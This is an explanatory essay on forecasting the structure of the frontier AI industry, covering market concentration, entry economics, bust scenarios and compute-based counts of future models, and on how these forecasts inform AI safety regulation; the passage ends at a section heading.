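# Forecasting the future AI industry and using the forecasts in global AI safety governance

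## What these assessments are and which safety decisions rest on them

People who assess the future of the AI industry estimate how many companies and countries will build the most advanced AI systems, how fast others will catch up, and how much of the market a few firms will hold. Governments, international bodies and independent researchers make these estimates using statistical models, written scenarios or surveys of experts. Safety policy depends on the estimates because laws take years to write and put into force, and the industry changes in the meantime.

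Forecasts of how many large AI models will exist can help a regulator decide how many staff to hire. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI with "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The officials who enforce those duties have to hire before they know how many models they will oversee. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. For a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the training compute of the largest model so far, its median estimate is 14 to 16 new models a year. In a hypothetical case where every model needs a yearly review and one examiner can do five a year, 20 models would require four examiners and 300 would require 60.

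### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. Any count of frontier developers depends partly on how near the counter requires them to be. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, is stricter and reserves "frontier AI" for general models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, which would exclude a company a few months behind the leader.

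Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). The numbers are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023 in Kumar and Manning's data, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement applies. Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, since better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. However, a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, while nobody can estimate capability that early.

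An open-weight model's developer publishes its trained parameters (the "weights"), so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. A closed-weight model stays under its developer's control, and customers use it through an interface. This matters for safety because a developer can patch or withdraw a closed model but cannot recall copies of an open one.

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, or of a key input such as chips. Economists commonly measure it in two ways. The four-firm share adds up the market shares of the four largest firms. The Herfindahl index (HHI) squares every firm's percentage share and adds the squares, so it runs from near zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Two invented markets with six firms each show why it helps to have both:

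| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Shares (%) | 60, 15, 10, 5, 5, 5 | 25, 25, 20, 20, 5, 5 |
| Four-firm share | 90% | 90% |
| Squares | 3,600 + 225 + 100 + 25 + 25 + 25 | 625 + 625 + 400 + 400 + 25 + 25 |
| Herfindahl index | 4,000 | 2,100 |

The four-firm share is the same in both markets, although one company dominates A and four rivals of similar size share most of B. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index value, which is 2.5 for A and nearly 5 for B.

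### The layers of the industry

An AI product depends on several industries, each building on the one before. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) divides them into hardware (processors, memory chips and networking equipment), infrastructure (data centres, cloud computing and their power supply), models, and applications (products such as assistants that do tasks for end users).

Concentration differs enormously between them. A study of supply-chain chokepoints, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), puts several markets on the Herfindahl index:

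| Layer | Market | Leading share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud | Large-scale cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Chips | High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Chips | Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Chips | Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

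On these numbers the model layer looks competitive, with an index below the level at which merger guidelines raise concern. But the figure for models is a proxy based on usage, and concentration is much higher when measured by revenue. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* (2026) reports an analysis by The Information in which two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, take 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups. However they split that share, the index for the group is at least about 3,960. Neither number is wrong, but the revenue comparison leaves out Google and the other established technology companies, and some of the revenue is inflated because the start-ups pass part of it on to cloud partners. The usage figure depends on how the proxy weighs cheap queries against expensive ones. Neither number measures how many organisations can train a frontier model, which is what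 a safety regulator most wants to know.

Companies in different layers also own stakes in each other. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it raised a further $26 billion privately from AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Several of those investors sell chips or computing capacity, and Google also trains rival models. Counting each firm as an independent competitor therefore overstates the number of separate decision-makers.

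### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, with a probability or an interval. For example, Kumar and Manning give a 90% probability to a range of 103 to 306 models, which can be checked by counting the models at the end of 2028.

A projection is a weaker claim than a forecast because it covers only what follows if stated trends and assumptions hold. Kumar and Manning's forecast contains the projection that if the computing power used for AI grows 4.1 times a year, there will be about 69 times as much in 2028 as in 2025 (4.1 × 4.1 × 4.1). The growth rate could turn out wrong, but the arithmetic would still be correct. To turn this projection into a forecast, Kumar and Manning varied the growth rate and other inputs at random and recorded the spread of results.

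A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, usually without a probability. In "Open Frontier", one of five scenarios that the Government Office for Science published in June 2026, AI progress slows after 2028, open-weight models nearly match closed ones, and by 2030 many companies and nations compete at the frontier. The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is, and assumes no UK government intervention in any of them, because it wants officials to test a policy against several futures and see where it fails.

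Forecasts and scenarios are easy to mix up, even within one document. One of the office's key findings is that the frontier market is "expected to remain highly concentrated toward 2030". This is a forecast, though it has no number attached, and it is hard to reconcile with the Open Frontier scenario coming true. The finding states what the office thinks will happen, while the scenario is for testing a law that would fail if the finding proved wrong.

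### The industry in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train frontier models. Meta and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, also train large models and are spending heavily to stay close behind them. DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese developer. No such list is complete, partly because developers do not release everything they train. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* notes that OpenAI recently withdrew the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after deciding that the model did not meet safety standards. A count of released models, such as Kumar and Manning's, would not include it.

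Anthropic's revenue figures are the most reliable, because the company had to file a prospectus before it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* cites an amended version of the prospectus, which reports revenue of $4.59 billion for 2025 and $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Prospectuses normally contain audited accounts for full years and unaudited ones for part-years, so the nine-month figure is probably unaudited. The net loss for those nine months was $104 billion, but a substantial part of the first half's loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and derivatives rather than the cost of running the business.

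OpenAI is still private. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* cites one unnamed person for the company's revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was $16.96 billion. Both figures are unaudited, and they are not directly comparable. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, notes that Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

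Annualised revenue, which scales up a recent period to a full year, is even less reliable. In the autumn, investors believed that OpenAI's was $70 billion because they had applied the 70% growth the company reported to an August figure of $40 billion. The September figure was about $50 billion, according to Business Today, and it is also unaudited. Anyone who had projected the industry's growth from the $70 billion figure would have started about 40% too high.

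Capital spending is better documented because the largest spenders are listed companies, though their full-year 2026 figures are still guidance, not accounts. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an analyst's running tally, lists these plans as of 30 October: Amazon $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, for a total of $720–740 billion. SpaceX plans to spend $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, in which the Ukrainian outlet Finance.ua summarizes Financial Times reporting. Anthropic owns far less infrastructure but has signed purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. These commitments are 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of the year.

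Projections that extend the recent growth of computing power assume that somebody will keep paying for it, which is uncertain. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* calculates from company filings that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in. In a Bank of America survey the same month, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large AI cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months.

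China's position is strongest in open-weight models. The Government Office for Science says that DeepSeek's January 2025 release, made for a fraction of what Western competitors spent, ended America's uncontested lead, and that by June 2026 China had become the leader in open-weight systems. That ranking doesn't show policymakers how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The office also expects many capabilities behind the frontier to become commodities, so a market with very few companies at the top could have many suppliers just below them.

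### Decisions that depend on a view of the industry

Some policies, usually called no-regret policies, make sense however the industry develops. Gahntz (2026) argues in *Who Wins AI?* that the structure of the AI market "is not settled", and counts interoperability requirements and easier switching between cloud providers among them. The following decisions are harder because a sensible choice in one future can be a bad one in another.

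- Whom a law covers. Legislators who write down a compute threshold are betting on where developers' models will sit relative to it years later. Even a perfect forecast of model numbers would not settle this. Kumar and Manning point out that European law would not reach models available only in China, which lowers the count, and that it might reach companies that modify someone else's model, which raises it.

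- How large a regulator must be. Kumar and Manning warn that a government which underestimates the number of models may build too little capacity, or may burden more companies than it meant to. The number of developers matters here as well as the number of models, since ten models from one company are probably less work to supervise than ten models from ten companies.

- Whether voluntary coordination can work. Among five developers there are ten pairs that have to trust each other, and among twenty there are 190. Small numbers do not guarantee cooperation, though. In the Government Office for Science's "Take-Off" scenario the United States controls the leading systems, China is close behind, and the race between them pushes safety aside. A scenario is not evidence that this would happen, but it describes a plausible way for an agreement among few parties to fail.

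- Which states must join an agreement. If American and Chinese companies do nearly all the frontier training, a deal between Washington and Beijing covers most of it. A deal that works by controlling chips also needs the Netherlands, where ASML is based, Taiwan for TSMC, and South Korea for the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung. If many more countries reach the frontier, the list of states that train models grows, and controls on chips do little about open-weight models already in circulation.

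- How long a rule stays useful. Kumar and Manning cite growth in the training compute of models of four to five times a year. At that pace a threshold set at the size of today's largest model is a factor of ten below the largest one in about a year and a half. In April 2025 roughly 30 publicly available models were already above 10²⁵ FLOP, and two were above 10²⁶. A frontier-connected threshold, which moves up with the largest model, keeps the list short. The price is that a model drops off the list when someone else trains a bigger one, although it has not become any less dangerous.

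## The economics that decides how many frontier developers survive

The number of companies a regulator will have to oversee depends on how many can afford to keep training frontier models. Economists expect the industry to favour a few large firms, because training is expensive and copying a finished model is cheap. That expectation is reasonable, but to predict how many firms will survive, a forecaster also has to estimate how much customers will pay and how hard the companies will compete on price.

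### High fixed costs and cheap copies

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) divides the costs of a large general-purpose model into three parts. Pre-training produces the model. Fine-tuning adapts it to a particular use and costs much less than pre-training. Inference is running the model for customers, and its cost rises with use.

Pre-training is a fixed cost, because the developer pays the same whether the model answers one question or a trillion. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate of over $100 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Such estimates usually count only the computing for the final training run, not earlier trial runs, data or researchers' salaries. The trained model is a file that the developer can copy to another server for almost nothing. After that, the developer pays only for the computing each answer takes.

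This favours larger developers. Suppose two developers each spend $5 billion training a model, then $1 per million tokens running it (tokens are short pieces of text, often a syllable or a word). The larger company sells 10 billion batches of a million tokens. Training adds 50 cents to each batch, so its average cost is $1.50. The smaller company sells 1 billion batches, at an average cost of $6. If the price is $2 per batch, the larger company makes $5 billion and the smaller one loses $4 billion, although their models and engineering are equally good.

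Economists call this an economy of scale. AI developers also benefit from economies of scope, since the same model can check computer code and plan a holiday, and each new use helps pay for the same training run. If these effects are strong enough, the market is a natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Vipra and Korinek point out that a single producer would in principle be cheapest, because rivals duplicate spending when they train similar models. But a single producer could also charge what it liked.

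The argument weakens when running a model is expensive, because then a smaller share of the total cost is fixed. *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud*, from Bloomberg Opinion, describes an August 2026 Citadel Securities chart in which the computing power needed to run AI gets more expensive while the price of tokens falls. Both large and small developers have to buy that computing power. A large developer can probably negotiate a better price, but it can't spread the cost over more customers as it can with training.

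### Monopoly at the frontier, competition behind it

In 2023 Vipra and Korinek saw a tendency towards natural monopoly at the frontier, because the best researchers and the largest clusters of chips are scarce and the early leaders had already secured many of them. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, because older chips are easier to get, more engineers know how to build the models, and the models tend to be smaller. A few dominant firms might then set the price of the best models while everyone else competed for customers who wanted something cheaper.

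Fourteen months later, the same two economists described a competitive frontier rather than a monopoly. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) counted 16 labs with a model better than the original GPT-4, according to a popular leaderboard on which people compare two answers with little other information. The top models were closely matched. OpenAI's best would beat Google's in about 55% of comparisons and the fourth-placed model, from Anthropic, in about 58%. OpenAI had also cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months.

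Korinek and Vipra did not conclude that the danger of concentration had passed. They compare the market with digital platforms in the early 2000s, where many entrants lost money for years because each hoped to be the one that survived. Eventually the losses became too large and one or a few companies took over. Economists call this market tipping. Whether AI will tip depends on how closely it resembles those platforms, and the resemblance is only partial:

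- Economies of scale and scope are at least as large in AI.
- Network effects are much weaker. A social network is more useful when more people join it, but someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when a neighbour signs up.
- User data helps developers improve their models, although it isn't the main source of improvement. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans, who shows that data can even favour a company that is behind, if each additional batch is worth much less than the last.
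- Habit keeps users where they are in both industries.

AI also has a feedback loop that the platforms lacked. A lab with better models can use them to write code and do research, which helps it build the next model sooner. This could make a small lead permanent, unless further progress gets harder as fast as the tools get better. Korinek and Vipra treat this feedback loop as a possibility and do not estimate its strength, which makes it hard to include in a forecast of how many developers will survive.

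### A simple entry model

Korinek and Vipra argue that a market of a given size supports fewer developers as training costs rise, but that a growing market supports more. The Cournot model, a textbook model of competition, quantifies both effects. In this model, each company chooses how much to sell, and the price falls as total sales rise. New companies enter as long as they can cover their fixed cost.

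Assume that n companies have identical costs and that demand is a straight line, so that the price equals a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity sold. If serving one more unit costs c, each company sells (a − c) / (b(n + 1)). Its profit before fixed costs is then:

V / (n + 1)², where V = (a − c)² / b

V measures the size of the market, but it is not the same as revenue. A monopolist would earn a quarter of V before paying its fixed cost. With n companies in the market, each can stay only if V / (n + 1)² is at least F, the fixed cost of a competitive model. Companies therefore keep entering until one more would raise (n + 1)² above V/F.

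| Number of developers | Profit of each before fixed costs, V = $200bn | The same, V = $800bn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.0bn | $200.0bn |
| 2 | $22.2bn | $88.9bn |
| 3 | $12.5bn | $50.0bn |
| 4 | $8.0bn | $32.0bn |
| 5 | $5.6bn | $22.2bn |
| 6 | $4.1bn | $16.3bn |

With a fixed cost of $5 billion, the smaller market can support five developers, since a sixth would reduce each developer's profit to $4.1 billion. If a competitive model costs $20 billion, the market can support only two. A market four times as large can support five even at the $20 billion cost. These numbers are illustrative, but a forecaster who knows only that training costs are rising cannot tell whether the number of developers will fall, because that depends on the ratio of V to F.

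For the same reason, the number of developers the market can support depends on how fast V and F grow. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier training runs grew about threefold a year over 15 years. Suppose F keeps tripling each year while V doubles. In the five-developer case, V/F starts at 40 and falls by a third each year, so the market supports four developers after one year, three after two, and one after four. If V grows faster than F, the market can support more developers.

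Recent sales suggest that V is growing fast, but they are weak evidence. According to Bloomberg Opinion, Anthropic's revenue grew by around 50% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, after 140% growth in an earlier quarter. Growth of 50% a quarter compounds to about fivefold a year, still more than threefold. However, one company's revenue can grow because it takes customers from rivals, and revenue is a poor guide to profit before fixed costs when developers are cutting prices. Outsiders also don't know F for the next generation of models.

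The model also assumes fairly gentle competition. In what economists call Bertrand competition, companies sell identical products and compete purely on price, undercutting each other until the price is no higher than the cost of running the AI. No company can then recover its training costs, and a market of any size supports only one developer. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of 2024 was close to this. Today's low prices may therefore mean that investors are funding competition that most developers will not survive, and they do not show that many will.

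The model may also count too few developers, because it requires each one to fund itself from sales of its AI models, and some don't have to. Meta gave away its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising, and a government could fund a frontier project for reasons unrelated to profit.

### Why a bigger market may not bring more developers

The entry model takes the fixed cost F as given, so a large enough market always attracts more firms. The economist John Sutton argued in 1991 that firms in many industries choose their fixed costs. If a company can win customers by spending more on research or advertising, a larger market makes that spending more worthwhile. Its rivals must then spend more too or lose their customers. The fixed cost therefore rises with the market, and the number of firms may hardly change.

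If F stayed fixed at $20 billion, growth in V from $200 billion to $2,000 billion would raise the number of developers from two to nine. If competition instead pushes F up to a tenth of V at every size, V/F stays at 10 and the market supports only two developers at either size. A model would then cost $20 billion in the smaller market and $200 billion in the larger one.

Sutton tested the idea on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, larger markets could have many small producers. Where advertising mattered, as in breakfast cereals, the leading firms kept a large share even in the largest countries. The mechanism could also apply to AI, because it does not depend on the product. It requires that companies can improve quality through fixed spending and that enough customers will switch to the better product.

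Frontier AI clearly meets the requirement on spending. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the computing power used in training and the performance of the resulting model. Korinek and Vipra note that these laws reduce the uncertainty of large investments. A developer that doubles its training budget can be fairly confident of getting a better model, whereas a cereal company that doubles its advertising budget is less sure of the result. Economies of scope add to the effect, because one improvement attracts customers in many markets at once.

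It's much less clear that enough customers will pay for the improvement. If most settle for a model that is good enough, a developer that outspends everyone else wins only the rest of the market, and the race to spend should slow. So demand for the very best models, rather than for AI in general, is probably the most useful thing to measure when applying Sutton's argument.

### Cheap substitutes, falling prices and new capital

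The best evidence that many customers will accept less capable models is a September 2026 survey of 200 companies by Enterprise Technology Research, reported by Bloomberg Opinion. Open-weight models accounted for more than a third of the companies' token use, up from 23% a year earlier, and respondents expected the share to reach 41% within twelve months. Spending has shifted less than token use, since companies tend to send bulk work to the cheapest model. Still, Microsoft and Meta, two large customers of Anthropic, have cut their internal use of its Claude models in favour of their own to save on token costs.

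Cheap substitutes help more companies stay in the AI business, but they may reduce the number at the frontier. A customer who moves to an open-weight model takes revenue from the developers who pay for the largest training runs. In the entry model, this lowers the V that frontier developers share, while F stays the same unless they slow their race. The sooner substitutes appear, the less time a leader has to recover its costs, and distillation, which trains a cheaper model on the answers of a more expensive one, can shorten that time.

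Falling prices can mean that the market supports more developers or fewer, depending on why they fall. When a developer finds a cheaper way to run its models, c falls and V grows, so the market can support more companies. When prices fall only because rivals undercut each other, customers gain but the margin that pays for training shrinks. Increased use may make up for some of the loss. Citadel's analysts were optimistic, arguing that cheaper AI was leading companies to use so much more of it that demand for computing would hold up.

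New capital has been the strongest force against concentration so far. Korinek and Vipra cite xAI, whose model ranked third within 17 months of the company's founding, as proof that someone willing to spend enough could enter. Capital lets developers operate at a loss for longer than the entry model allows, because investors expect V to be much larger later, but it does not change V/F. OpenAI and Anthropic together expect to spend $1.3 trillion on data centres, chips and computing through the end of 2030, according to Bloomberg Opinion. If investors stop expecting a larger V, the number of developers could fall quickly, even with no change in the technology.

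### Vertical integration and the competition authorities

Some developers own their suppliers or their route to customers, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs its own AI chips, trains its models on them, and sells the models as part of Gmail and its office software. An independent developer has to buy computing from a company that may also be its competitor. According to Vipra and Korinek, integration makes entry more expensive, since a newcomer may have to enter several markets at once to match the incumbents' costs. Integration can also benefit customers, because a company that owns two stages of production no longer has to pay a supplier's profit margin before adding its own.

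Much of the integration in AI happens through investments and contracts instead of mergers. When a cloud company invests in a developer, the developer often spends much of the money on that company's cloud. This arrangement keeps the developer in business but makes it less independent.

Competition authorities have focused on these ties. In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US Department of Justice, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the European competition commissioner issued a joint statement. Korinek and Vipra summarize their concerns as concentrated control of key inputs, large companies extending their power into AI markets, and partnerships that might restrict competition.

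The FTC's staff followed in January 2025 with a report on the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, Sharma (2026) reads the report as showing that trading cloud services for shares ties the most promising developers to the firms they might otherwise displace, and makes it harder for new cloud companies and independent labs to compete. Sharma wants the government to break up the cross-holdings, and his summary of the report leans toward that conclusion. The report did not find that anyone had broken the law.

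In March 2025 the UK's CMA decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft's influence had not grown into control. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry group found that competition was not working well in UK cloud services, which AI developers rely on, and recommended that the authority consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. In December 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Meta was shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp and whether Google was using publishers' content for AI on unfair terms. Opening an investigation does not establish wrongdoing, and neither case concerns the number of companies that can train a frontier model.

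The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has also studied competition in AI. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) cites the OECD's 2025 work and the CMA's on the risk that concentration locks customers in and creates infrastructure bottlenecks. In Nayebi's own model of public finances, however, concentration also increases AI profits, which gives governments more to tax. He presents this as an effect on budgets and does not recommend monopoly.

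These findings help a forecaster judge which developers are really independent of one another, but they are less useful for predicting how many there will be. An authority can block a merger, or lower F for newcomers by opening up access to computing, but it cannot make a sixth developer profitable in a market that can support only five.

### Would a financial bust leave fewer developers?

Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those of the railroads could concentrate the industry by letting dominant firms absorb their rivals, unless regulators act first. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published the piece on 3 November 2026. Share prices swung sharply later that month, and a Wall Street Journal passage in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy*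 (2026) describes an ongoing debate over how much damage a bust would do.

The comparison with railroads is fair as far as scale goes. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that US spending on data centres from 2025 to 2032 will equal 3.63% of GDP a year, against 2.24% for railroads between 1870 and 1890. Railroad spending went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, according to Fortune (2026), and peaked at nearly 5% of GDP in the early 1870s.

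Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes three industries that consolidated after a bust. Railroad ownership became concentrated after the panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of US track. Samuel Insull's electricity empire collapsed in 1932, and regional monopolies took over. After the telecom crash of 2000 to 2003, a few large carriers bought up bankrupt competitors.

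All three cases support Wheeler, but they don't show that the busts caused the consolidation. All three industries had high fixed costs and might have become concentrated without a crash. The railroads took about three decades and two more busts to consolidate into seven groups. In electricity, governments came to accept that local monopolies were the cheapest arrangement and regulated them as monopolies. Telecom fits Wheeler's argument best, since the survivors bought failed rivals within a few years.

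Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* predicts that a loss of confidence would force start-ups to sell cheaply to the technology giants, and lists similar deals that have already happened. Microsoft paid $650 million to license Inflection's technology and hired its chief executive. Google made a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI, and Nvidia made a $20 billion deal with the chip designer Groq. Each company took technology or staff without formally buying the start-up, which helps to avoid a merger review, although the FTC and the Department of Justice are investigating some of these deals. All of them happened during a boom, so rising costs alone can push smaller developers into deals with larger ones.

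Absorbing a frontier developer would be much harder. According to Bloomberg Opinion, Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion in its share offering, a hundred times the size of the Groq deal. A crash would lower the price but also hurt the buyers. Krugman notes in *After the Bubble Bursts* that the shares of the largest cloud companies had already fallen 27% from their peak and that insurance against default on AI companies' bonds had become far more expensive. Some of the cloud companies' recent profits also came from their stakes in developers. According to Sharma, Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

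The cloud companies would probably come out of a crash in a stronger position than the developers. They have other businesses, and as Bloomberg Opinion points out, they can make money whichever model a customer uses. The developers also owe them large sums. Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?* reports that Anthropic cannot cancel $498 billion of its infrastructure deals even if it never uses the capacity. The figure is second-hand and comes from an opinion article, but if it's roughly right, a sharp fall in sales would leave Anthropic negotiating with suppliers that are also its shareholders and competitors. Those suppliers could gain control of Anthropic without an ordinary takeover.

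A crash could also make it easier for newcomers to enter. The Indian Express' *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don’t grieve just yet* argues that idle data centres would become cheap, as surplus optical fibre did after the dot-com crash. Kshirsagar disagrees. Railroad track lasted for decades, but he estimates that AI chips are useful for one to three years, so newcomers who bought them second-hand would be competing against much better hardware. His argument seems right for frontier training, but it applies less to companies that only want to run existing models, since older chips are often adequate for that.

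In the entry model, a bust reduces the number of developers only if V falls by a larger percentage than F. In the market with V of $200 billion, F of $5 billion and five developers, three survive if the crash halves V and F stays the same. If F also halves, because chips get cheaper and investors refuse to fund ever larger training runs, all five can stay. Sutton's argument makes this second outcome more plausible, since F was high partly because the companies were racing each other. But a firm that can still raise money has a strong incentive to keep spending while its rivals can't, and then F does not fall.

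A crash among American companies would also leave foreign developers and open-weight models in place. *After the AI Bubble Crashes* (Baker, 2026) reports that an index of Chinese AI and technology shares fell by 40% while Chinese AI gained global market share. This shows that an industry can keep competing while its share prices collapse, though the evidence covers only a few months and measures market share rather than the number of developers. Wheeler's argument is therefore more convincing about the number of independent American developers than about the number worldwide.

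Sharma proposes unwinding the cross-holdings now, so that the failure of one company does not spread to the others. This would give the cloud companies less power over the developers in a crash. But it would also remove a source of capital that independent developers use to pay for training, and some of them might have to sell or merge sooner.

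## Counting future models from projections of computing power

The entry model requires figures that developers keep private, such as the cost of the next training run. Computing power is easier for outsiders to track. Kumar and Manning estimate how much of it AI will use each year, how much of that will go to training, and how many models of different sizes that training could produce. Their method counts models rather than developers, and one developer can train several models a year. The count still depends heavily on how concentrated the industry is assumed to be.

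### From computing power to a count

The data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of notable AI models. A model qualifies if it has over 1,000 citations, cost over $1 million to train, has over a million monthly users, set a record on a recognised test, or is clearly important to the history of the field. Kumar and Manning use 296 models from 2017 to 2023 for which Epoch has an estimate of training compute. They leave out 2024 because Epoch often adds models months after their release, and many of that year's smaller models were still missing.

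Kumar and Manning had two estimates of how fast AI's use of computing power grows. In the database, total training compute grew 6.3 times a year. In the compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario for the next few years, growth is about 3.4 times a year, the product of growth in the number of chips (1.35), their efficiency (1.65) and the share of them used for AI (1.5). They gave the lower estimate three times the weight of the higher one, which comes to about 4.1 times a year, and they admit that this weighting is subjective.

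Kumar and Manning assign 40% of that computing power in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training models that are released to the public. The rest goes to answering customers' queries or running experiments.

Kumar and Manning next need the largest-model share, the fraction of a year's training compute, across all released models, that went into the largest one. GPT-3 accounted for 46% in 2020, Google's Minerva for 15% in 2022, and Gemini Ultra for about 37% in 2023. For each future year, they draw a share between 5% and 50% at random from a distribution that favours low values and has a median of about 16%. They favour low values because they expect more developers to train at the largest scale, citing xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. Inflection was a poor example because it had already made a deal with Microsoft.

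The last step divides the compute among models of different sizes, grouped into bands that each span a factor of ten. From 2017 to 2023, the models in each band together used roughly ten times as much compute as those in the next band down. If that pattern holds, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the compute, those in the next band get 9%, and so on. Kumar and Manning let the ratio of compute between adjacent bands vary from about 8 to 12.6. A program then picks models at random from each band until the band's compute is used up, and counts how many exceed each threshold. They ran it 1,000 times and report the median and the range containing the middle 90% of results.

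The models of 2023 used a total of 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With growth of 4.1 times a year, the total reaches about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025, provided that training's share of all AI computing stays the same. If the largest model takes 16% of this, it uses about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Models between that size and a tenth of it use a total of 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP and average about 1.4 × 10²⁶ each, which implies 14 or 15 such models.

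| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10²⁵ FLOP by year-end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models above 10²⁶ FLOP by year-end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| All models above 10²⁷ FLOP by year-end | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest so far | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

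### Why the moving threshold gives a steady number

The last row of the table barely changes, although total computing power grows nearly seventyfold between 2025 and 2028. We can explain this with an approximation that follows from Kumar and Manning's assumptions but isn't in their paper.

Call the largest-model share s. Models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the year's training compute. If their sizes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, their average size is 0.39 times that of the largest. The largest takes a fraction s of all training compute, so an average one takes 0.39 × s, and the number of models is:

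0.9 / (0.39 × s), or about 2.3 / s

In the formula, the number of models depends only on the share. Total computing power does not appear because the models grow with it. The formula gives about 15 models at a share of 16%, 23 at 10% and 5 at 50%.

The median count stays at 14 to 16 models a year because Kumar and Manning assume that concentration won't change, drawing the largest model's share of training compute from the same distribution every year. They suggest that a constant number may appeal to regulators, and it would, but a regulator that hired for 15 models a year would have three times as many staff as it needed if one developer's largest model took half of all training compute.

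From the shares for 2020, 2022 and 2023, the formula estimates 5, 15 and 6 models near the frontier, compared with 7, 16 and 11 in the database. Three years are a limited test, but they suggest that the formula follows the rises and falls in the number of models and somewhat underestimates it.

The same reasoning works for a fixed threshold. If M is the training compute of the year's largest model and T is the threshold, the number of new models above T is about ln(M/T) / s, where ln is the natural logarithm. With a share of 15.8%, the exact median of the distribution before rounding, the results are very close to those of the full simulation:

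| New models in the year | Above 10²⁵, formula | Above 10²⁵, simulation | Above 10²⁶, formula | Above 10²⁶, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 23 | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| 2026 | 32 | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| 2027 | 39 | 40 | 24 | 23 |
| 2028 | 48 | 48 | 33 | 34 |

(The simulation columns are the differences between the year-end medians.)

This also explains why, as Kumar and Manning point out, the number of models above a fixed threshold rises by more each year, but more slowly than exponential growth. When the largest model grows 4.1 times, the logarithm goes up by a constant 1.4, and dividing that by the share gives about nine. So each year brings roughly nine more new models than the year before, or a little fewer when training's share of computing falls.

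### How much depends on concentration

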